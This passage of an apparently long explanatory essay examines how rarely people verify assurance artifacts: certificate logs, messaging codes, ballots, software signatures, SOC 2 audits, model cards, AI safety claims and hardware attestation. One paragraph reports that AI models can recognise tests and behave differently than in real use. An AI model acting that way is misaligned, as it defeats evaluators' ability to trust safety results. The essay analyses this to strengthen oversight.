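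Cloudflare's monitor had access to twelve certificates for one of the company's best-known addresses but raised no alarm. The failure was much like the counterexample, except that nobody at Cloudflare was dishonest. The usual argument for trusting domain owners to watch the logs is that an attack would harm them, as Sun and colleagues note in describing the system's assumptions. Cloudflare had that incentive, and the expertise, and still missed the certificates.

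### Did the system work?

There is a good case that the logs worked. People outside Cloudflare found the certificates in public data. Within 15 minutes of declaring an incident, Cloudflare had a list of nine certificates, and it could then search every logged certificate for Cloudflare's other names. The signatures left no doubt about which authority was responsible. Chromium's *Certificate Transparency* says the logs have also revealed problems at a large number of authorities, many of which hadn't known about them.

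But the first certificate had been public for 18 months by the time of the discovery. Those 18 months overstate the danger, because Fina revoked that certificate after 33 minutes. Fina's dates show that there were about 144 days in total when at least one certificate was in force. The discovery affected only three of the twelve certificates, because Fina had already revoked the rest. Cloudflare's own monitoring did not contribute to the discovery.

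Discovery also took luck, as Cloudflare acknowledges, because most DNS software doesn't require certificates to be logged. If Fina had kept the certificates out of the logs, they would still have worked against any such software that trusted Fina, and nobody reading the logs could have found them. Cloudflare says it is working to bring the logging requirement to DNS software.

The logs worked as designed, and the failure was mostly in how they were monitored. The case can't show how often monitoring fails, because wrongly issued certificates that nobody notices are never reported.

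## What people do when checking is left to them

Most people who rely on assurance artifacts know far less about them than Cloudflare does about certificates. The evidence on ordinary users comes mainly from experiments, the evidence on engineers from interviews, and the evidence on readers of audit reports mostly from investigations after something went wrong.

### Comparing security codes

Messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Signal encrypt each message so that only the recipient's phone can read it. To do this, the sender's phone gets the recipient's public key from the company's server. Someone who controls that server could give each phone a false key, read every message and pass it on, and the conversation would look normal to both users.

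The apps let users rule this out. Each phone computes a code from both users' keys, and the users compare the codes by reading them aloud or scanning one phone with the other. If the codes match, nobody is intercepting the messages.

Schröder, Huber and colleagues ran what amounts to an invalid-artifact test on people in *When SIGNAL hits the Fan* (2016). They gave 28 computer science students the Signal app, simulated an attack on their conversations, and watched whether the students could detect it by verifying the keys. Twenty-one failed to do so correctly. The researchers blamed the app's design and the students' incomplete understanding of what the keys were for.

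A second experiment, reported in *Is That You, Alice?* (2017), measured how much instruction helps. Vaziripour and colleagues asked 36 pairs of people to make sure they were really communicating with each other, using WhatsApp, Viber and Facebook Messenger. They warned the first 12 pairs that somebody might intercept their messages, but didn't mention the codes. Averaged over the three apps, 14% of these pairs' attempts to find and complete the comparison succeeded. The researchers also told the other 24 pairs that comparing codes was important, and their success rate was 79% overall and 96% on Viber.

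So most people can compare codes once they know they should. But finding the feature and finishing took them about 11 minutes on average, which is a long time to spend on each contact. The 79% also comes from people who had just received instructions from a researcher and had nothing else to do, so it measures ability and is only weak evidence of how many WhatsApp users compare codes on an ordinary day. The experiment didn't include an attack either, so it can't show how many pairs would have recognised a mismatch as a reason to stop.

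### Voters and their printed ballots

Some American polling places use ballot-marking devices. The voter chooses candidates on a touchscreen, and the machine prints a paper ballot, which the voter can read before putting it into a scanner. The paper is supposed to protect the election if someone has tampered with the machine, but it can do so only if voters notice when the printout is wrong.

Bernhard and colleagues tested whether voters notice errors on their printed ballots in *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020). They ran a mock election in Michigan with 241 participants, using real voting machines that they had modified to put one error on every printout. Without special prompting, 40% of participants looked at their printed ballots at all, and 6.6% told a poll worker that something was wrong.

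The researchers then tested ways to raise that share. Signs asking voters to check their ballots didn't help noticeably. Spoken reminders helped when they came after the ballot was printed and before the voter scanned it, though most errors still went unreported. Reporting rose much further when voters also had a written list of the candidates they were supposed to vote for, which gave them something to compare with the printout. With both the list and the reminder, most participants caught the error. A voter who has to remember choices in a dozen minor races is in roughly the same position as a software verifier who doesn't know which source repository to expect.

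Participants in a mock election have nothing at stake, so real voters may be more careful. But they would have to be much more careful for paper ballots to offer much protection in a close race. Suppose 100,000 people vote and one candidate wins by 1,000 votes. An attacker could reverse the result by switching just over 500 votes, and if 6.6% of the affected voters reported the change, about 33 people would complain.

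By the detection formula, that attack is almost certain to be caught, because at least one voter will notice. But a complaint proves very little. The machine has the only record of what the voter pressed, so a poll worker can't tell whether the machine was tampered with or the voter forgot what they pressed. The worker can let that person vote again, but this fixes one ballot and leaves the other 470 or so uncorrected. Officials would have to treat 33 scattered complaints as evidence of an attack, even though some voters would have complained without one.

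### Internet voters in Estonia

Estonia has official records of how often voters check their votes in real elections. Estonians can vote over the internet from a computer, and since 2013 they have been able to use a phone to confirm that the computer sent the vote they intended. After they vote, the computer displays a QR code containing the random number it used to encrypt the vote. The voter scans the code with an app, which fetches the encrypted vote from the election server, uses the random number to work out which candidate it is for, and displays the name. Voters typically have half an hour to do this.

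According to Estonia's electoral authorities, voters verified 3.4% of internet votes in the 2013 local elections and 5.3% in the March 2019 parliamentary election. The 2019 rate amounts to roughly 13,000 checks on 247,000 votes. In the elections between those two, the rate was about 4%.

These figures measure how often voters used the check, so they aren't comparable to the 6.6% from Michigan, which is the share of *altered* ballots that voters reported. An Estonian who scans the code might still overlook a wrong name. If everyone who checked noticed any change, a program that altered 100 votes at random in 2019 would have had a 99.6% chance of being noticed by at least one voter, even though about 95% of voters skipped the check.

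The chance would be lower if the program could guess from the computer's contents which voters had the app, and skipped them. An Estonian who sees the wrong name can at least vote again, since the system counts only the last vote.

### Engineers who sign and don't verify

Software engineers are a harder case to explain, because many of them understand signatures well. For *An Industry Interview Study of Software Signing for Supply Chain Security*, Kalu, Singla and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 security practitioners at 13 organisations about where in their work they made signatures and where they verified them.

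| What the signature covers | Engineers whose teams sign it | Engineers whose teams verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes by their own colleagues | 14 of 18 | 3 of 18 |
| Code changes by outsiders, where the team uses them in its products | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| The built program, before release | 14 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Packages from other suppliers | 6 of 18, after their own review | 3 of 18 |
| The finished product | 18 of 18 | Unknown, since customers would do it |

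Some of these teams treat the step as optional, including all three that verify other suppliers' packages. The zero for outside contributors is less significant than it looks, because only five of the engineers had any such code in their products. Even so, very few teams checked the signatures on the software they took in, although every team signed what it shipped.

One engineer at a company that makes developer tools thought everybody on the team signed their code changes, but said nobody really verified the signatures: "If somebody stopped signing their commits, I don't think much would really happen." Another said that most people who strictly sign everything have no meaningful process for verifying the signatures. A third had tried to interest customers in the company's signed container images, and as far as this engineer knew, none of them verified the signatures.

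Several of the reasons they gave are reasonable. A stranger's signature shows who signed the code, which doesn't help much in judging whether the code is safe. One engineer's team therefore has a colleague review outside contributions and sign off on the review. Another team scans each outside package, runs extra checks and signs a report of the results. Others rebuild packages from source, keep their own copies, or rely on checks built into a language's package system. One engineer said their team probably wouldn't check signatures on open-source packages but would want commercial software to be signed.

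These methods catch things that a signature can't, such as a bug the author introduced by accident. But they don't fully replace checking signatures, because a team may review source code and then install a package built from different code. One engineer also pointed out that vulnerability scanners look for published flaws and would probably miss a problem with a signature.

Four engineers, from three organisations, said teams sign mainly because a regulation, a customer or a platform requires it, and that requirement is met once the signature exists, even if nobody verifies it. Six engineers said the lack of verification was itself a problem, and five mentioned a shortage of expertise. The most common complaint, from ten engineers, was about managing keys, including how to make public keys available to whoever needs them.

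The interviewees described vulnerabilities, accidents and four deliberate attacks. In almost every case, their organisations fixed the immediate problem but left signing as it was. Only one event, a vulnerability, led a team to change how it used signatures. Schorlemmer and colleagues similarly found that the SolarWinds attack made no visible difference to signing on the package registries.

Eighteen people are too few to give a reliable rate for the industry, and Kalu and colleagues don't claim one. The sample also wasn't random. It started from the organising committee of a cloud-computing conference, many of whose members contribute to software security projects. I suspect such people verify more than most engineers do, which would make the low numbers more striking.

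Newer tools have largely removed only one of these obstacles, the need to manage keys. *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues) reports what 17 practitioners think of Sigstore, a service that replaces long-lived keys with short-lived certificates. The participants' roles and years of experience match those in the earlier study almost exactly, so this is apparently a second analysis of the same interviews rather than independent confirmation. Thirteen of the 17 worked at organisations that used Sigstore, and ease of use was its most popular feature. One engineer said that signing took one command and verifying took one more.

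Verification still lagged. Participants described limited automation for it, and some couldn't use Sigstore's public log because they had to check software on networks with no internet connection. Eight used the log, three of them only in a trial. Hardly anyone mentioned monitoring it for entries that shouldn't be there, and one of the few comments was about the effort involved. Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues suggest that practitioners either aren't monitoring the log yet or don't realise that the system depends on it. They tried to test their findings with a wider survey, but five months of requests produced only seven usable responses.

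### What a SOC 2 report is for

Suppose a bank wants to buy payroll software from a small company. The bank can't inspect the company's servers, so it asks for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant gives an opinion on the company's security. *The Delve Scandal*, a commentary by the law firm Jackson Lewis, describes these reports as evaluations of an organisation's internal controls over security, availability and privacy. The reports are voluntary in the United States, but many large customers won't buy from a technology company without one.

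A typical report starts with the accountant's opinion, followed by a signed statement from the company's management and a description of its systems. It then lists the controls, such as "the company deletes customers' data when they leave", with the accountant's test of each one and the result. In a Type II report, the accountant tests whether the controls worked over a period of months. The company may write the description and propose the controls, but the tests and conclusions must be the accountant's own.

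Customers don't always read far into the assurance reports they request. Corporate Compliance Insights describes procurement teams that demand a report, then relax and move on once they have it.

### The allegations against Delve

The startup Delve sells software for getting through such audits quickly. In March 2026, a former client writing under a pseudonym alleged in *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026) that the company gave its clients invented evidence, including minutes of board meetings that never took place, and wrote the auditors' conclusions itself for willing audit firms to sign. The company denies this. The allegations are based partly on the former client's experience and partly on a leaked spreadsheet that linked to hundreds of draft reports.

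DeepDelver found the same sentence about security software on employees' devices in 493 of 494 leaked SOC 2 reports. The sentence comes from the part of the report that should describe the individual company, and two other stock sentences, one of them ungrammatical, appeared in almost as many. The 493 figure spread furthest, usually as the share of reports that were "nearly identical", but shared sentences don't show that whole reports were the same. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, Delve attributes the similarities to standard industry templates, which could explain a good deal of the shared wording.

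It explains the test results less well. All 259 of the leaked Type II reports had the same conclusion about security incidents, with the same word missing, and all said that the control on changes to key staff couldn't be tested because no significant changes had occurred. If each company had a 90% chance of having no such change during the period, the chance that all 259 had none is about one in 700 billion. DeepDelver also found drafts that contained the auditor's verdict before the client had filled in a description of its business.

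These were drafts, however, and a template might contain placeholder results that an auditor later replaces. The dispute is therefore about what the auditors did before signing. DeepDelver alleges that they signed without real examination. In a reply quoted in a timeline from Infinity Compliance (2026), Delve says that it has "never signed an audit report" and that independent auditors review the evidence and issue the final reports. To settle this, someone would have to compare the drafts with the signed versions and look at the auditors' working papers.

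The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reports that the startup accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory. In a video on 3 April, the founders called the posts a "coordinated smear campaign" that mixed fabricated claims with data taken out of context. The next day, according to the same timeline, the chief executive apologised for operational gaps during the company's rapid growth and offered every customer a free new audit. Neither the apology nor the removal proves the fraud that DeepDelver alleges.

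The accountancy profession has acknowledged the general problem. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) doesn't mention Delve, but it warns that some audit firms rely too heavily on outside software and produce identical reports, risk assessments and tests for different clients. Such audits don't meet professional standards. American audit firms undergo peer review, in which other accountants inspect a sample of their work. The new guidance says that reviewing a single SOC 2 file is often not enough. If reviewers see warning signs, they may select about five audits led by different partners and compare the reports.

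The reports are confidential, so a bank that receives one usually can't tell that a few hundred other companies have the same test results. That part of the problem is *unverifiable* for the bank, however carefully it reads. But some oddities would be visible in a single copy. All 259 drafts paired the control on insurance against cyberattacks with a conclusion about whether any attacks had occurred. If that mismatch remained in the signed reports, anyone who read the page could have asked about it.

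DeepDelver's account of trying to use its own report suggests that readers vary a lot in how much they check. Quite a few large customers never opened the report and simply ticked a box. Others sent long security questionnaires, which the company answered with Delve's software, knowing that some of the answers were untrue. It lost several sales when customers asked to see the documents behind the answers, such as the report of a penetration test that had never taken place. DeepDelver is a single anonymous witness with a grievance, but also admits to misleading customers, which gives the story some credibility.

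Customers who don't ask such questions may be taking on more risk than they realise. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on the certifications may be legally liable if the certifications turn out to be flawed.

### Wirecard's missing bank balances

Official investigators have established much more about what happened at Wirecard, a German payments company. Wirecard reported large sums in accounts that a trustee supposedly held for it in Asia. In June 2020 the company admitted that €1.9 billion of this money, about a quarter of its balance sheet, probably didn't exist, and it filed for insolvency within days.

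Auditors normally check a bank balance by writing to the bank and having it reply directly to them, so the client never handles the answer and can't alter it. Wirecard's auditor, EY, had approved the company's financial statements for years. The German parliament's committee of inquiry reported in 2021 that EY had relied on confirmations from the trustee for the bank accounts instead of getting them from the bank in Singapore that was supposed to hold the money.

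The direct check exposed the problem as soon as somebody made it. By 2020 the money had supposedly moved to two Philippine banks, and both told EY that the documents bearing their names were fake. The Philippine central bank said none of the money had entered the country's financial system. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator, APAS, found that EY had breached its professional duties in its audits for 2016 to 2018. It fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new audits of listed companies and similar clients for two years.

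EY has described the affair as an elaborate fraud designed to deceive investors and auditors. This is true but incomplete, because auditors write to the bank to catch deceptions such as a forged confirmation from a trustee. Shareholders could not write to the bank themselves, and although they could see that an auditor had signed the accounts, they could not see that it had skipped this step.

### Which explanations hold up

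The best-supported explanation for why ordinary users don't check is that nobody tells them what to check, or when. In both the messaging experiment and the mock election, behaviour changed greatly when researchers changed the instructions. The messaging researchers ran their two groups one after the other, so differences between the groups may explain some of the improvement from 14% to 79%, but hardly most of it.

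Lack of expertise only partly explains why people don't check. Computer science students failed to verify Signal's keys, security engineers with decades of experience leave signatures unchecked, and EY's auditors knew how to write to a bank but did not. The messaging users lacked knowledge of only one procedure, which a short explanation could teach them.

Effort matters in some cases. Eleven minutes per contact is too much for most people, and DeepDelver's company adopted security policies it knew were inaccurate because rewriting them would have taken a week. But people also skip many easy checks. Reading a printed ballot takes a minute or so, and a letter to a bank costs almost nothing compared with €1.9 billion. None of these studies varied only the effort a check required, so they can't show how much more often people would check if it were easier.

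False alarms contributed to Cloudflare's failure, but it is mostly conjecture that they played a part for the groups discussed here. The main difficulties the engineers reported were with keys, compatibility and documentation, not false alarms. That may be because people who never verify signatures never see the false alarms.

The belief that someone else has checked is the most intriguing explanation but has the least evidence. The volunteer's dilemma would predict it, and some engineers do rely on the package system's own checks. DeepDelver says the company had doubts about Delve from the start but reasoned that it was probably all right if well-known startups were using it. Those startups may have reasoned the same way. To find out how common this is, researchers could give buyers the same flawed report, tell half of them that other customers had already reviewed it, and compare how many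 flaws each half finds.

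## Model cards and safety reports compared with the models

A model card usually contains only what the developer chose to write, whereas a SOC 2 report at least includes an outside accountant's opinion. Checking whether a model card is accurate requires testing the model.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in 2019, while at Google. Hugging Face adopted the format after they moved there, according to *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026). On Hugging Face, a card is a text file stored alongside the model, and many uploaders leave it out.

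The system cards of leading AI companies matter more. A company publishes one when it releases a major model, to report tests for severe risks, such as whether the model could help somebody make a biological weapon. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) note in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that OpenAI's recent system cards also describe work by outside evaluators, including the UK's AI Security Institute. Most models with system cards run only on servers the company controls, so outsiders can send them questions but can't examine them directly, whereas readers of a Hugging Face card can usually download the model and test it themselves.

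### What the cards contain and omit

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) and found a model card for 67% of them. The median card had about 238 words. The average was 436 because a few cards are very long, including one of about 2.8 million words. As developers adapted one another's models, the cards also tended to get shorter, and more of their text came from templates or automatic generation.

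In January 2026, Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download. They found model cards for 498 and safety-specific content in 376. They measured safety content mainly by searching for keywords, so a card that mentions a risk in passing can count alongside one that reports a careful test.

In *Model Hubs and Beyond*, Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues (2025) examined 500 sentiment analysis models, which label text as positive, neutral or negative. Four people checked each model's card against 39 points in Hugging Face's template and marked the information on each point as full, partial or missing. These were some of the most common gaps.

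| Part of the card | Models with no information |
|---|---|
| Uses the model is not suited to | 99% |
| Bias, risks and limitations | 96% |
| Recommendations for users | 96% |
| Intended direct use | 85% |
| Training procedure | 85% |
| Training data | 68% |
| Training settings | 59% |

For 23% of the models, a user couldn't tell from the available information what the output meant. A model might return "Label 0" or "Label 1", with nothing to show which was positive.

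These were mostly small models, many from individuals, and the big developers' cards may be better. But even well-regarded cards have gaps. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) examined five cards that earlier studies had praised and five from models trending on Hugging Face. All ten gave information about the quality of the data, training process or results. None explained how the developer protected the model against attacks, and only one gave details of any audit.

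### Running the models again

Kadasi and colleagues also ran their 500 models and compared the results with the scores in the model cards. They had chosen the 500 most downloaded of 1,207 sentiment models that used three labels. The top 100 accounted for more than 99.99% of all downloads, so the sample covered practically everything in general use.

Their measure was macro F1, which averages the F1 scores for the three labels. F1 combines precision, the share of texts labelled positive that are positive, with recall, the share of positive texts that the model finds. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, so a model with a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.72.

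The cards for about 60% of the models gave no score to compare. The researchers also excluded about 10% of the models because their cards did not report macro F1, and about 4% because of errors in running them. It isn't clear whether these exclusions overlap with the 60%, but between 130 and 200 models must have remained.

The researchers ran the models on three standard datasets of tweets, Amazon reviews and sentences from financial news. About 88% of the models with usable scores scored lower than the figures on their cards. The researchers concluded that 88% of developers overstate their models' performance.

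Almost no card identified the dataset behind its score, so the researchers could not repeat the developers' tests and used the three standard datasets instead. The experiment therefore can't show that the reported scores were false. A developer might honestly report 0.90 for a model tested on hotel reviews, and the same model might score 0.60 on tweets.

The comparison is even less reliable because the tweets and financial sentences are in English, while about half of the 50 most-downloaded models, judging by their names, were built for other languages. The paper's example of a popular model that performs poorly is a German model that ranked 12th for downloads and 266th on the easier tweets. That model may still be as good as its developer says, since it was tested on English text.

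The researchers tested the models on the complete datasets, including the portions that developers normally use for training. This helped the models that had been trained on those datasets, about 55 of the 500, because they had probably seen many of the test examples before.

The study is good evidence that a model card's score is a poor guide to how the model will perform on different text, but weak evidence that developers exaggerate. Most of the scores are unverifiable because outsiders can't tell which test produced them. Some may also be false, but this method can't identify which ones.

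The paper charts the differences on the three datasets but does not give an average. In a further test, the researchers collected 1,000 Reddit comments, mostly about politics in ten Asian countries, and had four students label them by hand. The models' average F1 score was 0.41 on these comments, compared with 0.74 in their cards. Guessing at random among three equally common labels would give about 0.33. The students often disagreed about the right label, which limits how well any model could have done.

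The amount of complete information in a model's card was a poor predictor of the model's performance. On most of the tests, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.15 to 0.23, where 1 would mean that better-documented models always performed better and 0 would mean no relationship. The correlation between the amount of complete information and the model's download ranking was much stronger, at 0.62.

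### Why a re-test rarely gives a yes or no

Re-testing a published score is like checking a signature, in that the verifier compares the issuer's claim with a result worked out independently. But a re-test takes far more computing time than a signature check, which takes a fraction of a second and either passes or fails. The new score will probably differ a little from the published one, so somebody has to decide how much of a difference matters.

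Reported scores for the same model can differ widely even when everyone is honest. *Rollout Cards* (2026) cites two published scores for LLaMA-65B, a language model from Meta, that were 14.9 percentage points apart on a multiple-choice test called MMLU. The testers had used different versions of the test software, which can determine the model's answer in different ways. For example, one version may take the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability, and another may take the full answer with the highest probability.

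A reader could allow for this if testers published their settings, but they rarely do. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 5,079 results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the test, and found that 98% of the results lacked at least one detail needed to reproduce them. For 383 of the models, the only scores came from third parties, so there was no developer's claim to compare them with. Only 12 models had both a developer's score and someone else's.

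A careless re-test can also make an honest developer look dishonest. MTEB is a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search it by meaning. *Maintaining MTEB* (2025) describes how the leaderboard replaced the scores developers reported in model cards with a central collection of verified results. At first, some models did much worse than reported. Certain models need a short prefix on each piece of text, such as a word marking it as a search query. Once the maintainers supported these prefixes, they could reproduce the reported performance of the BGE models, one of the affected groups.

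*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports the most encouraging re-test of commercial models. It compares AI companies' published scores on coding benchmarks with new results from a single test program, adjusted slightly for each family of models. The new results matched the published scores, within the margin of error, for 61 of 66 combinations of model and benchmark.

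The five misses aren't much of a warning sign, because with a 95% margin of error, about three of 66 correct scores would fall outside it by chance. But the margins also leave room for some exaggeration. If a model solves about 75% of 500 tasks in one attempt at each, the margin is nearly four percentage points either way, so a company could add two or three points to the score and probably pass.

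The result also depended on a good test program. The researchers' program did better than the default open-source ones that practitioners typically use, so someone using a default program might have wrongly concluded that the companies had inflated their scores.

### Safety claims that outsiders can't re-test

An AI company's coding scores are among its easiest claims to check, because the tasks are often public and a program can mark the answers. Safety claims are harder to check. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe five common types of safety claim. For each type, they give an invented example, the material needed to evaluate the claim, and what companies typically leave out.

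| Example of a claim | What a re-test would need | What is typically missing |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses 94% of harmful requests in a benchmark | The requests, the model version and the rules for judging answers | The requests, instructions to raters and the reason for the pass mark |
| Safety training cut toxic output by 80% | The model before training, the training settings and the tests | The tests and the "reward model" that scored answers during training |
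| Outside testers found no dangerous help with weapons | The test procedure and the threshold for "dangerous" | The procedure and the reason for the threshold |
| The model refuses 99% of attempts to get round its safeguards | The attempts, the model version and the rules for judging answers | The attempts and the rules |
| The model poses a low risk to critical infrastructure | The scope, method, scoring and testers' qualifications | A clear method and access for outsiders |

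The paper argues that the NeurIPS conference, one of the main venues for AI research, should demand more evidence for such claims. Its assessments are the researchers' judgements, not counts of what a sample of system cards disclosed. The table may also be too pessimistic in places. HarmBench, the benchmark in the first example, is public, so anybody with access to the model could run it. But without the company's rules for judging answers, an outsider who got 85% would not know whether the company's 94% was wrong.

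Missing details can change what a claim means. For example, a model might refuse 99% of attempts to get round its safeguards. If each attempt has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A reader who doesn't know how many attempts the testers allowed can't tell whether 99% is reassuring.

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the overall pattern an "evidential inversion". The claims with the greatest consequences, such as that a model is safe enough to release, come with the least material for checking them. Under the costly-verification models, nearly the reverse should happen, with checking concentrated on the claims that a dishonest issuer would gain from making.

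Companies have a good reason to keep some material secret. A full set of questions about making a biological weapon, with marked answers, might help somebody make one. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this and propose that approved reviewers see such material in confidence. If even that is too dangerous, they would let a paper mention the result but not use it to argue that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release. Readers cannot distinguish a company with strong but secret evidence from one with weak evidence, although the first company might find this rule unfair.

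Anthropic was fairly open about Claude Mythos Preview, which it released in April 2026. It published a technical report and a risk assessment, and the UK's AI Security Institute and another British research centre, CETaS, carried out independent evaluations. Vishwarupe and colleagues still conclude that outsiders can't reproduce the safety claims, because Anthropic redacted important sections and relied heavily on internal methods for testing the model's abilities.

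OpenAI's policy leaves outside testing largely to the company's discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company's safety framework 25% for third-party replication. OpenAI says it will work with outside evaluators if it decides a release needs deeper testing, and "when available and feasible". The 25% score measures this written commitment, not how often replication happens. It is hard to find a published re-test of a frontier safety claim that shows the company's result alongside an outsider's.

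Even an exact re-test might not settle whether a model is safe. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which found that models can tell tests from real use and change their behaviour between the two. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test, or that was trained on the test questions, would get the same good score from an outsider as from its developer. The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which grades developers on what they disclose, found that no major developer adequately reported how much its test questions overlapped with its training data.

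Anyone can download and test open-weight models, but the safety statements in their model cards are often too vague to test. Chae and colleagues give the example of a warning that a model "may generate harmful content", which no experiment could disprove. The developer doesn't explain how it tested the model or what made it fail.

Many of these models also get part of their behaviour from other models, for instance by being trained on their outputs. Model cards rarely disclose this in a standard way, so a company that builds on such a model may not know where the model's safety behaviour came from or whose tests would be relevant.

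### Who reads the cards

In October 2026, the US health department dropped a federal requirement for model cards, partly because doctors weren't reading them. The rule, in force since January 2025, required makers of certified health-record software to give users 31 facts about any predictive tool the software offered, such as a sepsis alert. The facts included who paid for the tool, what data it learned from and how well it worked.

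The department's health IT office, ONC, removed the requirement as part of a wider cut in regulation. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) gives reducing the burden on developers and healthcare providers as a main aim of the rule. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that ONC justified dropping the cards partly by saying that clinicians rarely opened them during care. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that ONC had cited a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness when it first proposed the change.

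Most of the public comments opposed the change. Some argued that the office had the wrong readers in mind, because the people who need a card are the hospital staff who choose, buy and oversee the software. This is a fair point, since a doctor on a night shift can't do much with a table of validation results. If one committee reads the card and rejects a bad sepsis alert, it protects every patient in the hospital, much as a package registry protects its users by checking an upload.

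But the comments don't show how often these committees read cards, or whether they test anything in them. Nonalgorithmic gives no rate for clinicians either. Reliable figures on how often buyers, deployers or regulators read cards or test their contents are hard to find.

Download counts can't show whether people read model cards. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 66,909 Hugging Face models and found that the most popular tenth had longer cards than the least popular 80%. People may prefer models with good cards, or well-known developers may write longer cards, or developers may improve a card after its model becomes popular. Many downloads also come from automated programs, with nobody looking at the page. Among the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models, Chae and colleagues found that downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance-related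 language the cards contained.

Some evidence of a public body checking what AI tools do comes from a pilot run by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, rather than from model cards. In the pilot, AI helps decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Records described by Nonalgorithmic show that, in the first three months, the agency in charge sent compliance demands to four of the six AI suppliers for problems such as late decisions and denials that seemed wrong. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The gap isn't an error rate, because the AI may have been passing doubtful cases to people as intended. Still, a hospital could learn more from records like these than from the supplier's own description, especially if it also had a card setting out what the supplier had promised.

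That use of a card fits its inventors' aim, which was to inform readers rather than prove anything. The California Attorney General's Office (2026), in a letter about the proposed federal rule, compared the health-software cards to nutrition labels. Someone with a nut allergy can use a food label without testing the food in a laboratory. Similarly, a card that describes a model as built for English tweets could keep a German hotel chain from using it on guest reviews. This could work without anyone checking the claim, because the developer has little reason to invent a limitation.

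This is a good defence of listing limitations and unsuitable uses, but Kadasi and colleagues found those parts missing from nearly every card. It is a much weaker defence of a system card's conclusion that a model is safe enough to release, because the company benefits if people believe that conclusion.

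## Attestations, signatures and activity logs from AI systems

A hospital can't tell from a model card whether the model described is the one answering its requests, or what else is running on the server that receives them. Several newer kinds of evidence cover what AI systems run, produce and do. Server hardware can attest to the software it is running, developers can sign model files, image generators can attach signed labels to their output, and companies can keep logs of what their AI agents do.

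### A request to an attested AI service

Suppose the hospital wants an AI service that runs on rented cloud servers to summarise patients' notes, but doesn't want the cloud company's staff to read them. Cloud companies offer *confidential virtual machines* for this purpose. These are virtual computers whose memory the processor keeps encrypted so that even the host machine's administrators can't read it. Remote attestation lets the hospital check whether it is dealing with such a machine and what software the machine started with.

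Eisoldt and colleagues describe the process for Intel and AMD processors. On Intel's version, it goes roughly like this:

1. Before the virtual machine starts, a protected module hashes its firmware and initial configuration and stores the result in a register. During startup, the firmware adds measurements of the operating system and boot settings to further registers.
2. The hospital's software sends a random number. The machine requests a report from the protected module, which contains the measurements and that number. An old report would contain the wrong number, so nobody can reuse one.
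3. A separate protected program checks the report and signs it. The signature comes with certificates that lead back to Intel.
4. The hospital's software verifies the signature and certificates, confirms the random number, and compares the measurements with the values it expects. It sends the notes only if everything matches.

Software that starts later can't erase an earlier measurement. To add measurement *m* to a register holding *R*, the machine replaces *R* with the hash of *R* and *m* together. The final value therefore depends on every component and the order in which they started.

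The comparison in step 4 is the hardest part for a customer. A genuine Intel machine running software that copies every note to an outsider would still produce a valid report, and only the measurements would differ. So the hospital has to know which measurements belong to acceptable software. Either it trusts a list from the supplier, or somebody rebuilds the software from source code and works out the values, and this has to be repeated after each update.

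The measurements may also leave a lot out. Eisoldt and colleagues note that the initial measurement on AMD's version typically covers only the virtual firmware. Two machines with the same firmware would give the same value, even if one had an operating system altered to record every prompt. Measured direct boot partly fixes this by also measuring the kernel, its initial files and its startup settings. But if the model's weights load from disk after that, the report doesn't cover them unless the service's own software measures them. If it doesn't, the operator could switch to a cheaper model without changing the report. Flaws in the hardware can also undermine a valid report.

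### When the cloud provider does the comparing

Eisoldt and colleagues found that all the major cloud providers keep control of critical parts of the software that customers have to trust, and also perform the attestation in most of their services.

A provider can take part in the process at several points. It may supply the firmware that takes the measurements, or a virtual version of the security chip that stores them, which typically keeps its data in a file on the provider's host. It may also run the service that compares the evidence with expected values and sends the customer a signed "pass". A dishonest provider running this service could sign a pass for any machine, and the signature would still verify as genuine in the hospital's software.

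This still protects the notes from a technician who has access to the host but not to the attestation service, and from an intruder in the same position. It is much weaker against the company itself, or against a government that can give the company orders, and some customers need protection from them. The German certification body gematik requires confidential computing for electronic patient records because the operator must be technically unable to get at the keys or build profiles of users. An attestation that the operator controls is poor evidence that this requirement is met.

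*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider set of tools. It rates 20 ways of governing AI while it is in use, including monitoring, verification and enforcement, and finds that 15 rest on technology that major companies already run commercially. But that readiness assumes that the company running the model cooperates and that users have no more than medium capability. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state running the model. The ratings cover what is available and don't show how many customers use it.

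iPhones automatically check attestations from Private Cloud Compute, the Apple servers that handle some of their AI requests. The phone encrypts a request only to servers that attest to running software listed in a public log, and outside researchers can inspect that software. The check happens on every request without the user having to know about it, and if it fails, the data doesn't leave the phone. The user still has to trust Apple, because the company also supplies the phone's checking code.

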